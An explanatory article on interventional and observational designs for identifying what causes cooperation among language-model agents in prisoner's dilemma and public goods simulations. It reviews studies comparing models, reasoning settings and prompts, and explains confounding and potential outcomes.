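# Interventional designs for identifying causes of cooperation in AI agent simulations

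## Social dilemmas, simulated agents and what counts as a cause

An interventional design for studying simulated AI agents is an experiment in which the researcher sets one property of an agent, or of the text it receives, keeps the rest of the set-up fixed and measures the effect on behaviour. The agents are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. A program sends the model the rules of a game and the state of play, the model replies with a move, and the program computes the result and sends the next message. Researchers run these simulations to learn how AI agents treat one another, and sometimes as a substitute for experiments on people. They often study cooperation because economists and psychologists have long studied it with games whose rules fit into a short prompt.

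Many findings from these games take the form "agents of this kind cooperate more". The property that defines the kind may or may not cause the cooperation, and most designs in this field exist to test whether it does.

### Two games

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, used the standard payoffs:

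| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for partner | 0 for you, 5 for partner |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for partner | 1 for you, 1 for partner |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 points rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1 point, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Repetition complicates the argument for defecting because a partner can respond by defecting in a later round. In Ye and colleagues' simulation, players met for ten rounds, so each earned 30 points if both always cooperated and 10 if both always defected.

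The public goods game extends the problem to groups. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave language models a version in which four players start with 100 points each and either contribute all of them to a group project or keep them. The project doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among the four players, so each contribution of 100 points gives every player 50, including the contributor. If *k* of the other players contribute, a player who keeps the endowment earns 100 + 50*k* and a player who contributes earns 50 + 50*k*. Contributing therefore always lowers a player's own earnings by 50 points, yet each player earns 200 if everyone contributes and only 100 if no one does. Earnings range from 50 for a lone contributor to 250 for a lone free-rider.

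The same structure holds for any group of *N* players and any multiplier *r*, as long as *r* is above 1 (the group gains from a contribution) and *r*/*N* is below 1 (the giver loses from it). Researchers can therefore change *r* to vary how much a player gains by free-riding. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses three-player games with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, which return about 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97 of each unit to the giver. At 2.9 the game is still formally a dilemma, but a player gains almost nothing by free-riding.

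### What a simulated agent consists of

A simulated agent has several parts, and an experimenter can change each of them. One is the model itself, e.g., OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another is the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. Li and Shirado's system prompt told the model that it was taking part in a study and should read the instructions carefully. A persona describes who the agent is supposed to be. Ye and colleagues' persona described a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff.

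The history visible to agents also differs a good deal between studies. A model retains nothing of the game between calls, so an agent's only memory of earlier rounds is what the program writes into the prompt. Li and Shirado showed their agents only the previous round's choices and earnings. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where seven agents play fifteen rounds of a public goods game, each agent sees the rules, its own last five rounds and anonymised data on everyone's contributions, sanctions and payoffs, but not the others' reasoning.

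The reasoning setting determines whether the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and at what length. Some models do this by design, while others, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, let the user switch it on and off.

Finally, the sampling temperature can affect how often agents cooperate. A model produces text token by token (a token is a word or part of one). At each step it assigns a probability to every candidate token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, the software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, so a value below 1 makes likely candidates even likelier. Suppose an agent's move depended on a single draw, with odds of 60 to 40 for cooperation at temperature 1. At temperature 0.3, the odds would be about 79 to 21. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely candidates. At 0.95, the software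 draws only from the likeliest candidates that together reach 95% of the probability, so a move with a 3% chance might never occur. Ye and colleagues set temperature to 0.3 and top-p to 0.95, whereas Li and Shirado mostly kept the providers' defaults. This difference alone means that cooperation rates from the two studies are not strictly comparable.

Because of the random draws, two runs (complete simulated interactions) with identical settings can end differently. Researchers therefore repeat each combination of settings, called a cell. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* repeats each cell 10 times, Ye and colleagues 30 times, and Li and Shirado 100 times. A computer generates its sequence of draws from a number called the random seed, so researchers can reproduce a sequence by reusing its seed or get a new one by changing the seed. A seed in the researcher's own program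 controls things like a randomly playing opponent's moves, but it controls the model's token draws only if the model's provider allows this.

The usual outcome measure is the cooperation rate. In a one-shot game it is the share of runs in which the agent cooperates. In a repeated game Ye and colleagues compute it within each run, as

cooperation rate = (number of rounds in which the agent cooperates) / *T*,

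where *T* is the number of rounds, and then compare runs. An agent that cooperates in seven of ten rounds scores 0.7. Thirty runs with two agents and ten rounds contain 600 decisions, but the decisions within a run depend on one another, so Ye and colleagues count 30 independent observations and not 600. Coding rules also enter the figure. Their program allows one retry for an answer it cannot parse and then records a defection, which means that a model with untidy formatting would look less cooperative than it is.

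### Three claims about one property

Take explicit reasoning as the property of interest. A researcher might make any of the following claims about it:

- Agents that reason cooperate less. (association)
- Making agents reason lowers their cooperation. (average effect)
- This agent defected in this run, and would have cooperated had it not reasoned. (single-run counterfactual)

Li and Shirado's results include evidence that reasoning is associated with less cooperation. OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason before it answers, contributed in 20 of 100 one-shot public goods games, while GPT-4o, which has no such built-in step, contributed in 96 of 100. But o1 came out about seven months after GPT-4o, and Li and Shirado had to assume that the two share foundations in training data and algorithms. If OpenAI also changed something else between the models, that change is a confounder if it affects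 cooperation, because it varies along with reasoning.

Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a medical example of how badly a confounder can mislead. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded more often than a small puncture among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). Doctors had given surgery to 77% of the patients with large stones, which were harder to treat, and to only 24% of those with small ones, so the overall comparison mostly reflected which patients got which operation.

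To measure the average effect, Li and Shirado kept GPT-4o and the game the same and changed the instruction, requiring the model to write a set number of reasoning steps before deciding. Cooperation fell from 0.96 to 0.33 with fifteen steps. Because this intervention kept the model fixed, differences between developers' models or between releases cannot explain the drop.

The single-run counterfactual is a third kind of claim, since it concerns one sequence of events that has already happened. *Simulation Intelligence* (Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues, 2021) describes the three kinds as rungs of a ladder (seeing, doing and imagining), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Data from a lower rung almost never settle questions on a higher rung.

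### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make these distinctions exact with a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Let *i* stand for a run, and let the treatment be the instruction to reason. *Y*ᵢ(1) is the outcome if the agent in run *i* gets the instruction, and *Y*ᵢ(0) the outcome if it does not, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Both are potential outcomes. The effect in run *i* is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0), and the average effect is

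E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] = E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)],

where E stands for the mean over runs. The association is another quantity. If *A* records whether an agent in fact reasoned, it equals E[*Y* | *A* = 1] − E[*Y* | *A* = 0], the mean among the agents that did minus the mean among those that did not.

The difference in means and the average effect can even have opposite signs. Ding generates 500 artificial patients for whom a treatment does harm on average, with an effect of about −0.5. A doctor who knows how each patient will respond treats only those it will not harm, and the treated patients do 2.17 better than the untreated. A doctor who flips a coin gets a difference of −0.55, close to the true effect. The coin flip makes *A* independent of the potential outcomes, so the difference in means is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

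No experiment reveals both potential outcomes of one unit. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference" (quoted in Athey and Imbens, 2016, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*). Running the same simulated agent with the treatment and then without it does not solve the problem if the random draws differ, because the two runs are then two units, even if they start from the same prompt. Ding gives a parallel case: a man who had a headache yesterday without aspirin, and has none today with it, has not observed both of his potential outcomes, since he might have recovered today anyway. He counts as two units, before and after. In a simulation, only a rerun that shares the random draws comes close to revealing the missing outcome.

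An average effect, then, does not show what would have happened in a particular run under the other condition. If half of all runs end in cooperation both with and without the treatment, the average effect is zero, but the treatment could be changing nothing or flipping the result of every run. Large effects are more informative. Goyal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, propose that simulation studies report the probability of necessity, which is the share of runs with both the cause and the outcome in which the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. It equals 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the outcome rates with and without the cause. In Li and Shirado's experiment, with defection as the outcome, *p*₁ is 0.67 and *p*₀ is 0.04, which gives 0.94. So about 94% of the defections under fifteen-step reasoning would have been cooperation without it,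 though the figure does not identify which ones. It is exact if reasoning never turns a would-be defector into a cooperator, and otherwise it is a lower bound.

Groups add another difficulty, preemption, which Lavin and colleagues discuss for simulated epidemics. One agent's defection in round two may have caused cooperation to collapse, but cooperation may still have collapsed without it, because another agent would have defected in round three.

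The notation also assumes that a unit's outcome does not depend on the treatment of other units, which is doubtful when agents play against each other. It further assumes that the treatment has only one version. Ding's example of a violation is an intervention on body mass index, since diet, exercise and surgery can lower the index equally but affect health differently. "Reasoning" also has more than one version. Besides the fifteen-step instruction, Li and Shirado tried a prompt that asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again, which cut cooperation by 57.7%. Both versions reduced cooperation, but a third might not, so each estimate applies only to the version tested.

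### What simulation offers, and how it can mislead

Simulation removes many of the usual obstacles to experiments. Experiments on people need their consent, and those who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Some treatments would also be unethical to give or to withhold. In a simulation, the researcher's code assigns the treatment. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the intervention then comes from the experimental protocol and not from the dynamics under study, whereas a community on a real platform may adopt strict rules because it already has a problem. Runs are also easy to repeat, and researchers can vary attributes they could not assign to human subjects, such as age or nationality, by adding a line to an agent's persona, although this assigns only a description of the attribute.

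All of this gives an unbiased estimate of what a particular edit does in a particular simulator. Researchers can go wrong in at least three ways when they describe that result in broader terms.

The edit may change more than the researcher intended. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model fills in unstated details from everything in its prompt. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. The model may drift into playing a serious athlete if the coach speaks in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach keeps to generalities. The two conditions then differ in the person as well as the coach. This mechanism does not depend on the task, but Lin and colleagues tested simulated survey respondents and simulated users asking for book or film recommendations, not players of games, so how far the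 problem extends to cooperation experiments remains to be measured.

Agents change their behaviour in response to their partners. When Li and Shirado put two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents in one group for ten rounds, the GPT-4o agents began at 95% cooperation and the o1 agents at 20%. The GPT-4o agents then cooperated less, the o1 agents cooperated somewhat more, and the group settled below 50%. If a researcher treated some members of a group and used the rest as the untreated comparison, the treatment would alter the behaviour of both.

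The result may also depend on the wording or on the model. Ye and colleagues wrote the same strategic persona as a paragraph and as a descriptive bullet list. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. Changing the format made a difference of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

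## Comparing released models without intervening

The simplest study of cooperation puts several finished models through the same game and compares how often they cooperate. Every model gets the same rules, payoffs and prompts, so these cannot explain a difference in the results. However, the researcher does not control how the models themselves differ. A developer first trains a model to predict a very large body of text (pretraining), then trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (post-training). Two released models usually differ in size, pretraining text, post-training and default style, such as how much they write before answering, and any of these differences could affect cooperation.

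Replacing one model with another is a kind of intervention, and it has a well-defined effect, such as the difference in how many tokens groups of each model contribute. But a researcher who credits that effect to one property of the models is relying on a correlation, because the developers set that property along with everything else. For example, *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* uses Qwen2.5-7B to represent high reasoning capability and Llama3-8B to represent instruction-following and intuition. These models come from different companies, Alibaba and Meta, and differ in many ways besides reasoning.

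A hidden difference in training can account for nearly all of a gap between models, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) showed for tests of knowledge and mathematics in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They compared 56 base models (models without post-training), divided into those trained before and after November 2023. For the same amount of computation in pretraining, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on tasks of each kind, both gaps shrank to about half a point. The additional training also produced similar gaps among the older models, which scored about 9 and 22 points higher with it than without it. The newer models' advantage therefore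 probably came from more practice at such tasks, rather than from better use of computation. Some models' training data may likewise contain more game theory than others', and developers rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to check.

### Reasoning models in a public goods game

*Corrupted by Reasoning* compares four "traditional" models with OpenAI's reasoning models. Each run has seven agents, all copies of one model, and lasts 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joins one of two institutions, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pool. Contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and paid out only to the institution's members. Agents then receive another 20 tokens for a second stage, in which members of the sanctioning institution can reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gives the target one token or takes away three. The other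 institution has no sanctions. If no one punishes, each agent earns 52 tokens a round when all contribute fully and 40 when no one contributes.

| Model | Runs | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Choices of the sanctioning institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% |
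| GPT-4o | 5 | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 5 | 11.07 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 5 | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 1 | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5 | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

Every traditional model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. A summary of *Corrupted by Reasoning* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes this as a correlation, but also suggests a cause: reasoning lets models adapt quickly to the game's incentives. The evidence for that cause is the agents' written justifications for their contributions. Free-riding came up in 28.3% of justifications among models whose cooperation declined, and in 0.1% among models whose cooperation grew. But the researchers had grouped the models by their behaviour, and an agent that contributes nothing tends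 to give reasons for contributing nothing, whatever the actual cause.

The reasoning and traditional models also differ in other ways. All the reasoning models are OpenAI's, while the traditional ones come from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. Comparing only OpenAI's models removes the difference in developer, and a gap remains, but it is much less even. GPT-4o is more than eight tokens ahead of o1-mini but only about one ahead of o3-mini at high effort. The traditional models ran at temperature 1.0, whereas the reasoning models used their own internal settings. The prompts also told every agent to write out its reasoning before choosing, so the traditional models reasoned too, though more briefly. The comparison is therefore between models trained to reason at length and models that were not.

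The agents' choice of institution changed their incentive to contribute. If all seven join the same one, a contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the giver. With two members it returns 0.8 tokens, and an agent alone in an institution gets back 1.6 and so profits from contributing. Models whose agents sorted themselves differently therefore faced different incentives under the same rules, and their mean contributions partly reflect which institutions the agents chose.

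To check whether the result depended on their payoffs, the researchers reran Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini once under each of six changes to the multiplier, the punishments or the endowment. Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its endowment and o1-mini between 7% and 50%, so the contrast evidently does not depend on one particular set of payoffs. But the reruns do not address confounding, because the two models differ in the same ways whatever the payoffs.

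### More effort within one model

The three o3-mini rows come from one model at three settings of reasoning effort. Mean contributions rise with effort, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57 tokens. In the other rows, reasoning goes with lower contributions, so a prediction based on them would have been wrong.

At high effort, the agents' contributions split between large and small amounts, which the means do not show. At low and medium effort, contributions stayed around ten tokens, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.0, but at high effort the standard deviation was 8.6. The published percentages imply that, of the 105 decisions in the single high-effort run, 69 were contributions of 15 tokens or more, 31 were contributions of 5 or less, and only 5 lay in between. Free-riding was 7.2% at low effort, zero at medium effort and 29.5% at high effort. With only one run, the standard deviation describes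 variation within that run and does not indicate how a second run would have turned out.

Earnings moved in the opposite direction from contributions, falling from 43.7 tokens per agent per round at low effort to 41.5 at medium and 37.0 at high. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, and rewards only move tokens between agents, so without punishment the average payoff would be

40 + 0.6 × mean contribution,

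or about 47.5 tokens at high effort. Punishment accounts for the missing 10.6 tokens or so. The high-effort agents contributed the most of the three and still earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Whether effort made o3-mini more cooperative depends on whether one looks at contributions or at what the group earned.

At least three explanations could reconcile the rise within o3-mini with the low contributions of reasoning models in general. Something other than reasoning, such as the post-training data, may have lowered contributions in OpenAI's reasoning models. Alternatively, the effort setting has no "off" position in this study, so all three versions of o3-mini had the same training in reasoning. That training could lower contributions at every setting, while longer reasoning raises them again. The rise could also be due to chance, particularly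 at high effort, although the low and medium settings had five runs each. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Li and Shirado, who compared off-the-shelf models across six games, got closer to an answer by also changing the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o.

### Twenty-five models from seven providers

Comparing more models shows more of the range of behaviour but doesn't remove the confounders. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, for a total of 826,990 decisions. All models ran at temperature 1.0 without a system prompt, with the options labelled with neutral letters in random order. The models were fairly similar in games of coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5%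 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games.

Affonso calls the provider (the company that developed the model) the dominant predictor of cooperation. Four Claude models cooperate the most, at rates between 69.0% and 71.5%. But the providers' ranges overlap a good deal, with Anthropic's models at 39% to 72%, OpenAI's at 2% to 54% and Google's at 8% to 57%. Affonso made only a descriptive comparison, judging that there were too few models per provider for a formal test.

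Even if provider predicts cooperation well, it can only be a proxy for the cause, which might be the pretraining data, the post-training method, the sizes of model that the company sells or the dates of its releases. Affonso suspects post-training, particularly Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a model learns to judge and revise its answers using a written set of principles. That is plausible, but Affonso concedes that observational data cannot identify the mechanism.

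Provider is also confounded with the choice of opponents. To save money, Affonso tested nine more expensive models only against scripted players, usually once per combination of game and opponent. The other 16 also played one another and copies of themselves. The four Claude models with cooperation rates near 70% played only scripted players, while the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, at 39% and 40%, were among the 16. Affonso interprets the 30-point gap as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more, but the difference in opponents could also explain it.

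The published response rates allow a rough adjustment for differences in opponents' moves. After a round in which its opponent had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and Haiku 4.5 (without extended reasoning) 68.5%. After a defection, both cooperated about 5% of the time. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in 72% of those earlier rounds and Haiku's in only 50%. If Opus had kept its response rates but faced the same mix of moves as Haiku, its cooperation rate after the first round would drop from 68% to 49%, compared with Haiku's 37%. The gap would shrink from about 32 points to 12. This probably corrects too much, because some scripted players respond to cooperation with cooperation, so Opus's own moves produced part of its more favourable mix. Still, differences between opponents may explain a large share of the apparent difference between the models.

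The same data offer little evidence that reasoning models are generally less cooperative. Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate was 39.3% with extended reasoning on and 39.8% with it off. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 26.5% and 28.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than its V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%.

### Describing, choosing and forming hypotheses

Comparing released models is still useful when the aim is to describe them, as it often is. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports one such study, in which researchers from King's College London and the University of Oxford ran seven tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A good description includes more than the average cooperation rate. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of ninth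 rounds and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds against the same kinds of scripted opponent.

Someone choosing a model needs to know the effect of swapping one whole model for another, not which difference between the models causes it. A firm that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in games like Affonso's would see the defection rate rise from about 50% to about 94%. But the comparison has to come from a setting similar to the one where the model will be used. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, giving 94% of its tokens, yet it cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games, well below GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek-V3, which had both been less generous in the other study. The two studies differ in their games, partners and sanctions, and either ranking alone would mislead a buyer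 whose application resembled the other study. Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, and they also consider current behavioural tests a limited guide to risks in deployment.

Comparisons can also help researchers choose what to test next. Across three generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% in OpenAI's Mini models and rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. All six played under the same protocol, so a change in training is a plausible cause, which studies of training stages, such as *Coopshift* (2026), can investigate. The obvious explanation may be wrong, however. Models seemed to treat copies of themselves specially, but Za and colleagues ran controlled experiments and found that models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose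 choices were likely to match their own.

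## Changing how much a model reasons

When researchers compare released models, they cannot separate reasoning from everything else that differs between the models. They can get closer to its effect by changing the amount of reasoning themselves. Here are four ways to compare more reasoning with less, roughly from the weakest control to the strongest:

| Method | What stays the same | What else changes |
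|---|---|---|
| Pair a reasoning model with a sibling from the same developer | Game and prompt | Training, release date, output length |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Model and game | Prompt text, often the answer format, output length |
| Ask the model to reflect and answer again | Model, game and first prompt | An extra message, with the first answer now in view; output length |
| Switch a thinking mode on or off | Model, game and prompt | Output length, sometimes token limits |

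Thinking models and ordinary instruction-following models from the same family differ in how they reason as well as how much. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares the two types in seven model families. The thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, against 3–15% for the others, and acknowledged uncertainty in 25–85%, against 4–28%. These differences could affect play in a game where the partner's move is unknown.

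The other three methods keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) fixed. But telling a model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, is a compound treatment, an edit meant to change one property that changes several. Asking the model to reflect also adds text, and may suggest that its first answer was wrong.

A thinking switch avoids these problems because the prompt can stay identical. However, a model may still reason when the switch is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), which mostly tested earlier models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, found that models trained for both modes do not fully separate them. A model can also reason in its visible reply unless the prompt tells it to give only the answer. If the switch makes no difference, that may be because the model reasoned in both conditions.

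### Steps and reflection in GPT-4o

In Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps, the largest effect within a single model. Five or six steps were enough to lower the rate by about 60%, and adding more did not raise it again.

The model wrote its steps as a list in JSON, a structured data format, followed by its conclusion. In the other conditions it replied in plain text, so the no-step and 15-step conditions also differ in format. Format alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Li and Shirado report that cooperation fell as the number of steps grew. Their program also prompted the model again whenever the list had the wrong length, which could bias the result if, say, answers that favoured contributing tended to be too short.

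The reflection experiment did not use JSON. After GPT-4o answered, it was told "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Cooperation fell by 57.7%, to around 41%. This must be a relative drop, since each rate comes from 100 trials and a drop in percentage points would be a whole number. The result makes it less likely that the JSON format caused the fall in the first experiment. But the message also directs the model to the outcomes and asks it to reconsider. A third condition that said only "respond again" would show how much of the drop comes from repeating the question.

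The content of the steps could also have led the model to defect. In one five-step example, GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed cooperation, analysed defection and compared the two. Its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the game prompt had not told it to pursue its own interest. A language model's next words depend on the words before them, so a sentence about self-interest just before the conclusion could push the model towards defection, regardless of how much it had deliberated.

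A control with neutral steps would test this. The researcher would keep the JSON format, the number of steps and their approximate length, but have the model write about something irrelevant to the choice, such as a landscape. If cooperation stayed near 96%, the drop would be due to the content of the reasoning rather than its length or format. If it fell to about 33%, length or format would be enough to cause the whole drop. Another condition could ask for 15 steps about the group's total earnings. If cooperation then stayed high, the effect would depend on what the model reasons about. Li and Shirado ran neither control. Their result is still valid as the effect of asking GPT-4o to reason, because the model wrote the self-interested step itself. It is still unknown whether longer reasoning with different content would have the same effect.

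### Three sibling pairs and one switch

Li and Shirado also compared three pairs of sibling models, and compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on. Besides the public goods game, the models played a prisoner's dilemma, in which the partner receives 200 points if the model gives 100, and a dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none. The dictator game measures generosity and is not a social dilemma, because a gift doesn't increase the total number of points. The researchers ran 100 trials of each game.

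| Model | Share given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 41.0% | 100% | 99% |
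| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.1% | 96% | 93% |

More reasoning goes with less cooperation in every comparison, but the gap varies widely. In the two dilemmas, the gap between sibling models is 76 to 98 percentage points for OpenAI and Google. Switching on Claude's reasoning, the only comparison here within one set of weights, lowers cooperation by 4 points in one dilemma and 6 in the other. A two-proportion z-test, the type of test Li and Shirado use, gives P-values of about 0.04 and 0.03 for those differences. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable when there are so few defections, gives about 0.12 and 0.06, so chance could plausibly explain them. The drop in Claude's dictator game gifts is much clearer.

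Claude may respond less to reasoning than other models do, so its results don't show that training accounts for most of the gap between sibling models. GPT-4o's cooperation fell by 63 points when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 was 76 points, so reasoning could account for much of it.

The models also played games in which they could give up points to punish someone who had behaved selfishly. When a participant took points from a third party, GPT-4o gave up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart. But DeepSeek's and Anthropic's reasoning models punished less than their counterparts when they were the victims and more when someone else was, so the reasoning models were not consistently less willing to give up points to enforce a norm.

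### Groups with more reasoning models

In their last experiment, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 agents into groups of four, with zero to four o1 agents in each. Each of the five combinations played 100 ten-round public goods games, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be. Groups with more o1 agents cooperated less. Cooperation stayed very high in all-GPT-4o groups and hovered around 20% in all-o1 groups.

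The all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the all-o1 groups 740. These figures appear to be each group's total gain over what its members would have had if they had kept all their points. Each 100-point contribution adds 100 to the group's total, so the maximum gain is 4,000 (four players contributing in all ten rounds). If so, the GPT-4o groups cooperated about 98% of the time and the o1 groups about 19%, which matches the reported behaviour. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free-riding on their contributions, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings.

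Because Li and Shirado chose the composition of each group, these runs show the effect of replacing one model with another, but they do not isolate the effect of reasoning. A more direct test would use GPT-4o for every agent and vary how many agents receive the step-by-step instruction, from zero to four.

### Newer models with thinking on and off

Later comparisons that keep the model's weights the same show much smaller effects, or none. In Affonso's cooperation games, cooperation was 0.5 percentage points lower with thinking on in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.0 points lower in Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 508 to 587 runs per setting. If the runs are independent, the published standard deviations imply 95% confidence intervals of about −5 to +4 points for Haiku and −5.5 to +1.5 for Gemini. Even the largest drops in these intervals are far smaller than the 63-point drop in GPT-4o. However, the models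 also wrote visible text with thinking off, so the games may compare more reasoning with less, rather than with none.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter "off" condition. It included two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with medium reasoning and one with no reasoning and instructions to return decisions without any explanation. The other agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model without a thinking mode, all with chain-of-thought prompts. The agents played four one-shot dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which players gain by undercutting each other's prices.

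All the recent models defected, usually in 100% of cases, and Gemini did so with and without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it defected in about 80% of cases. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, a model may have learned the conclusions of such reasoning and no longer need to write it out.

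But the instructions may also explain the result. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, which in a one-shot dilemma means defecting. Li and Shirado's prompt named no goal and described the best strategy as uncertain. If a model already defects every time without reasoning, reasoning cannot lower its cooperation further. The CoopEval result therefore shows that recent models can defect without reasoning, but not how reasoning would affect them if they weren't told to maximise their own points.

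GPT-4o's behaviour in two public goods games suggests that instructions strongly affect cooperation. It contributed in 96% of trials with Li and Shirado's basic prompt, but in only about 20% in the other game, where it was told to maximise its points and given a chain-of-thought prompt. Both games return half of each contribution to the giver, but they differ in group size and in how much the group gains. The goal and the reasoning prompt also changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

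*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the effect of reasoning is not uniform. It tested four models under three reasoning conditions and found that chain-of-thought prompting did not consistently stop the larger models from cooperating where standard game theory predicts defection.

### Reasoning and a partner's strategy

An average cooperation rate can hide a change in whom an agent cooperates with. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and two were instruction-tuned (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B).

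The partners followed fixed probabilities that depended on the previous round. The strongly generous partner opened with cooperation and always continued after mutual cooperation. If the agent exploited it, it still cooperated 18% of the time. The strongly extortionate partner opened with defection, cooperated 69% of the time after mutual cooperation and never cooperated straight after the agent had exploited it. There was also a mild version of each. Jung and colleagues measured responsiveness as

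cooperation rate with generous partners − cooperation rate with extortionate partners.

The reasoning models averaged +0.29 and the instruction-tuned models −0.03. The reasoning models differed widely, from +0.53 for Qwen3-8B to +0.02 for Olmo. They also cooperated more than the instruction-tuned models in one-shot games without information about the partner's reputation (60% against 20%), but only ten of the 1,010 trials in the set were games of this kind.

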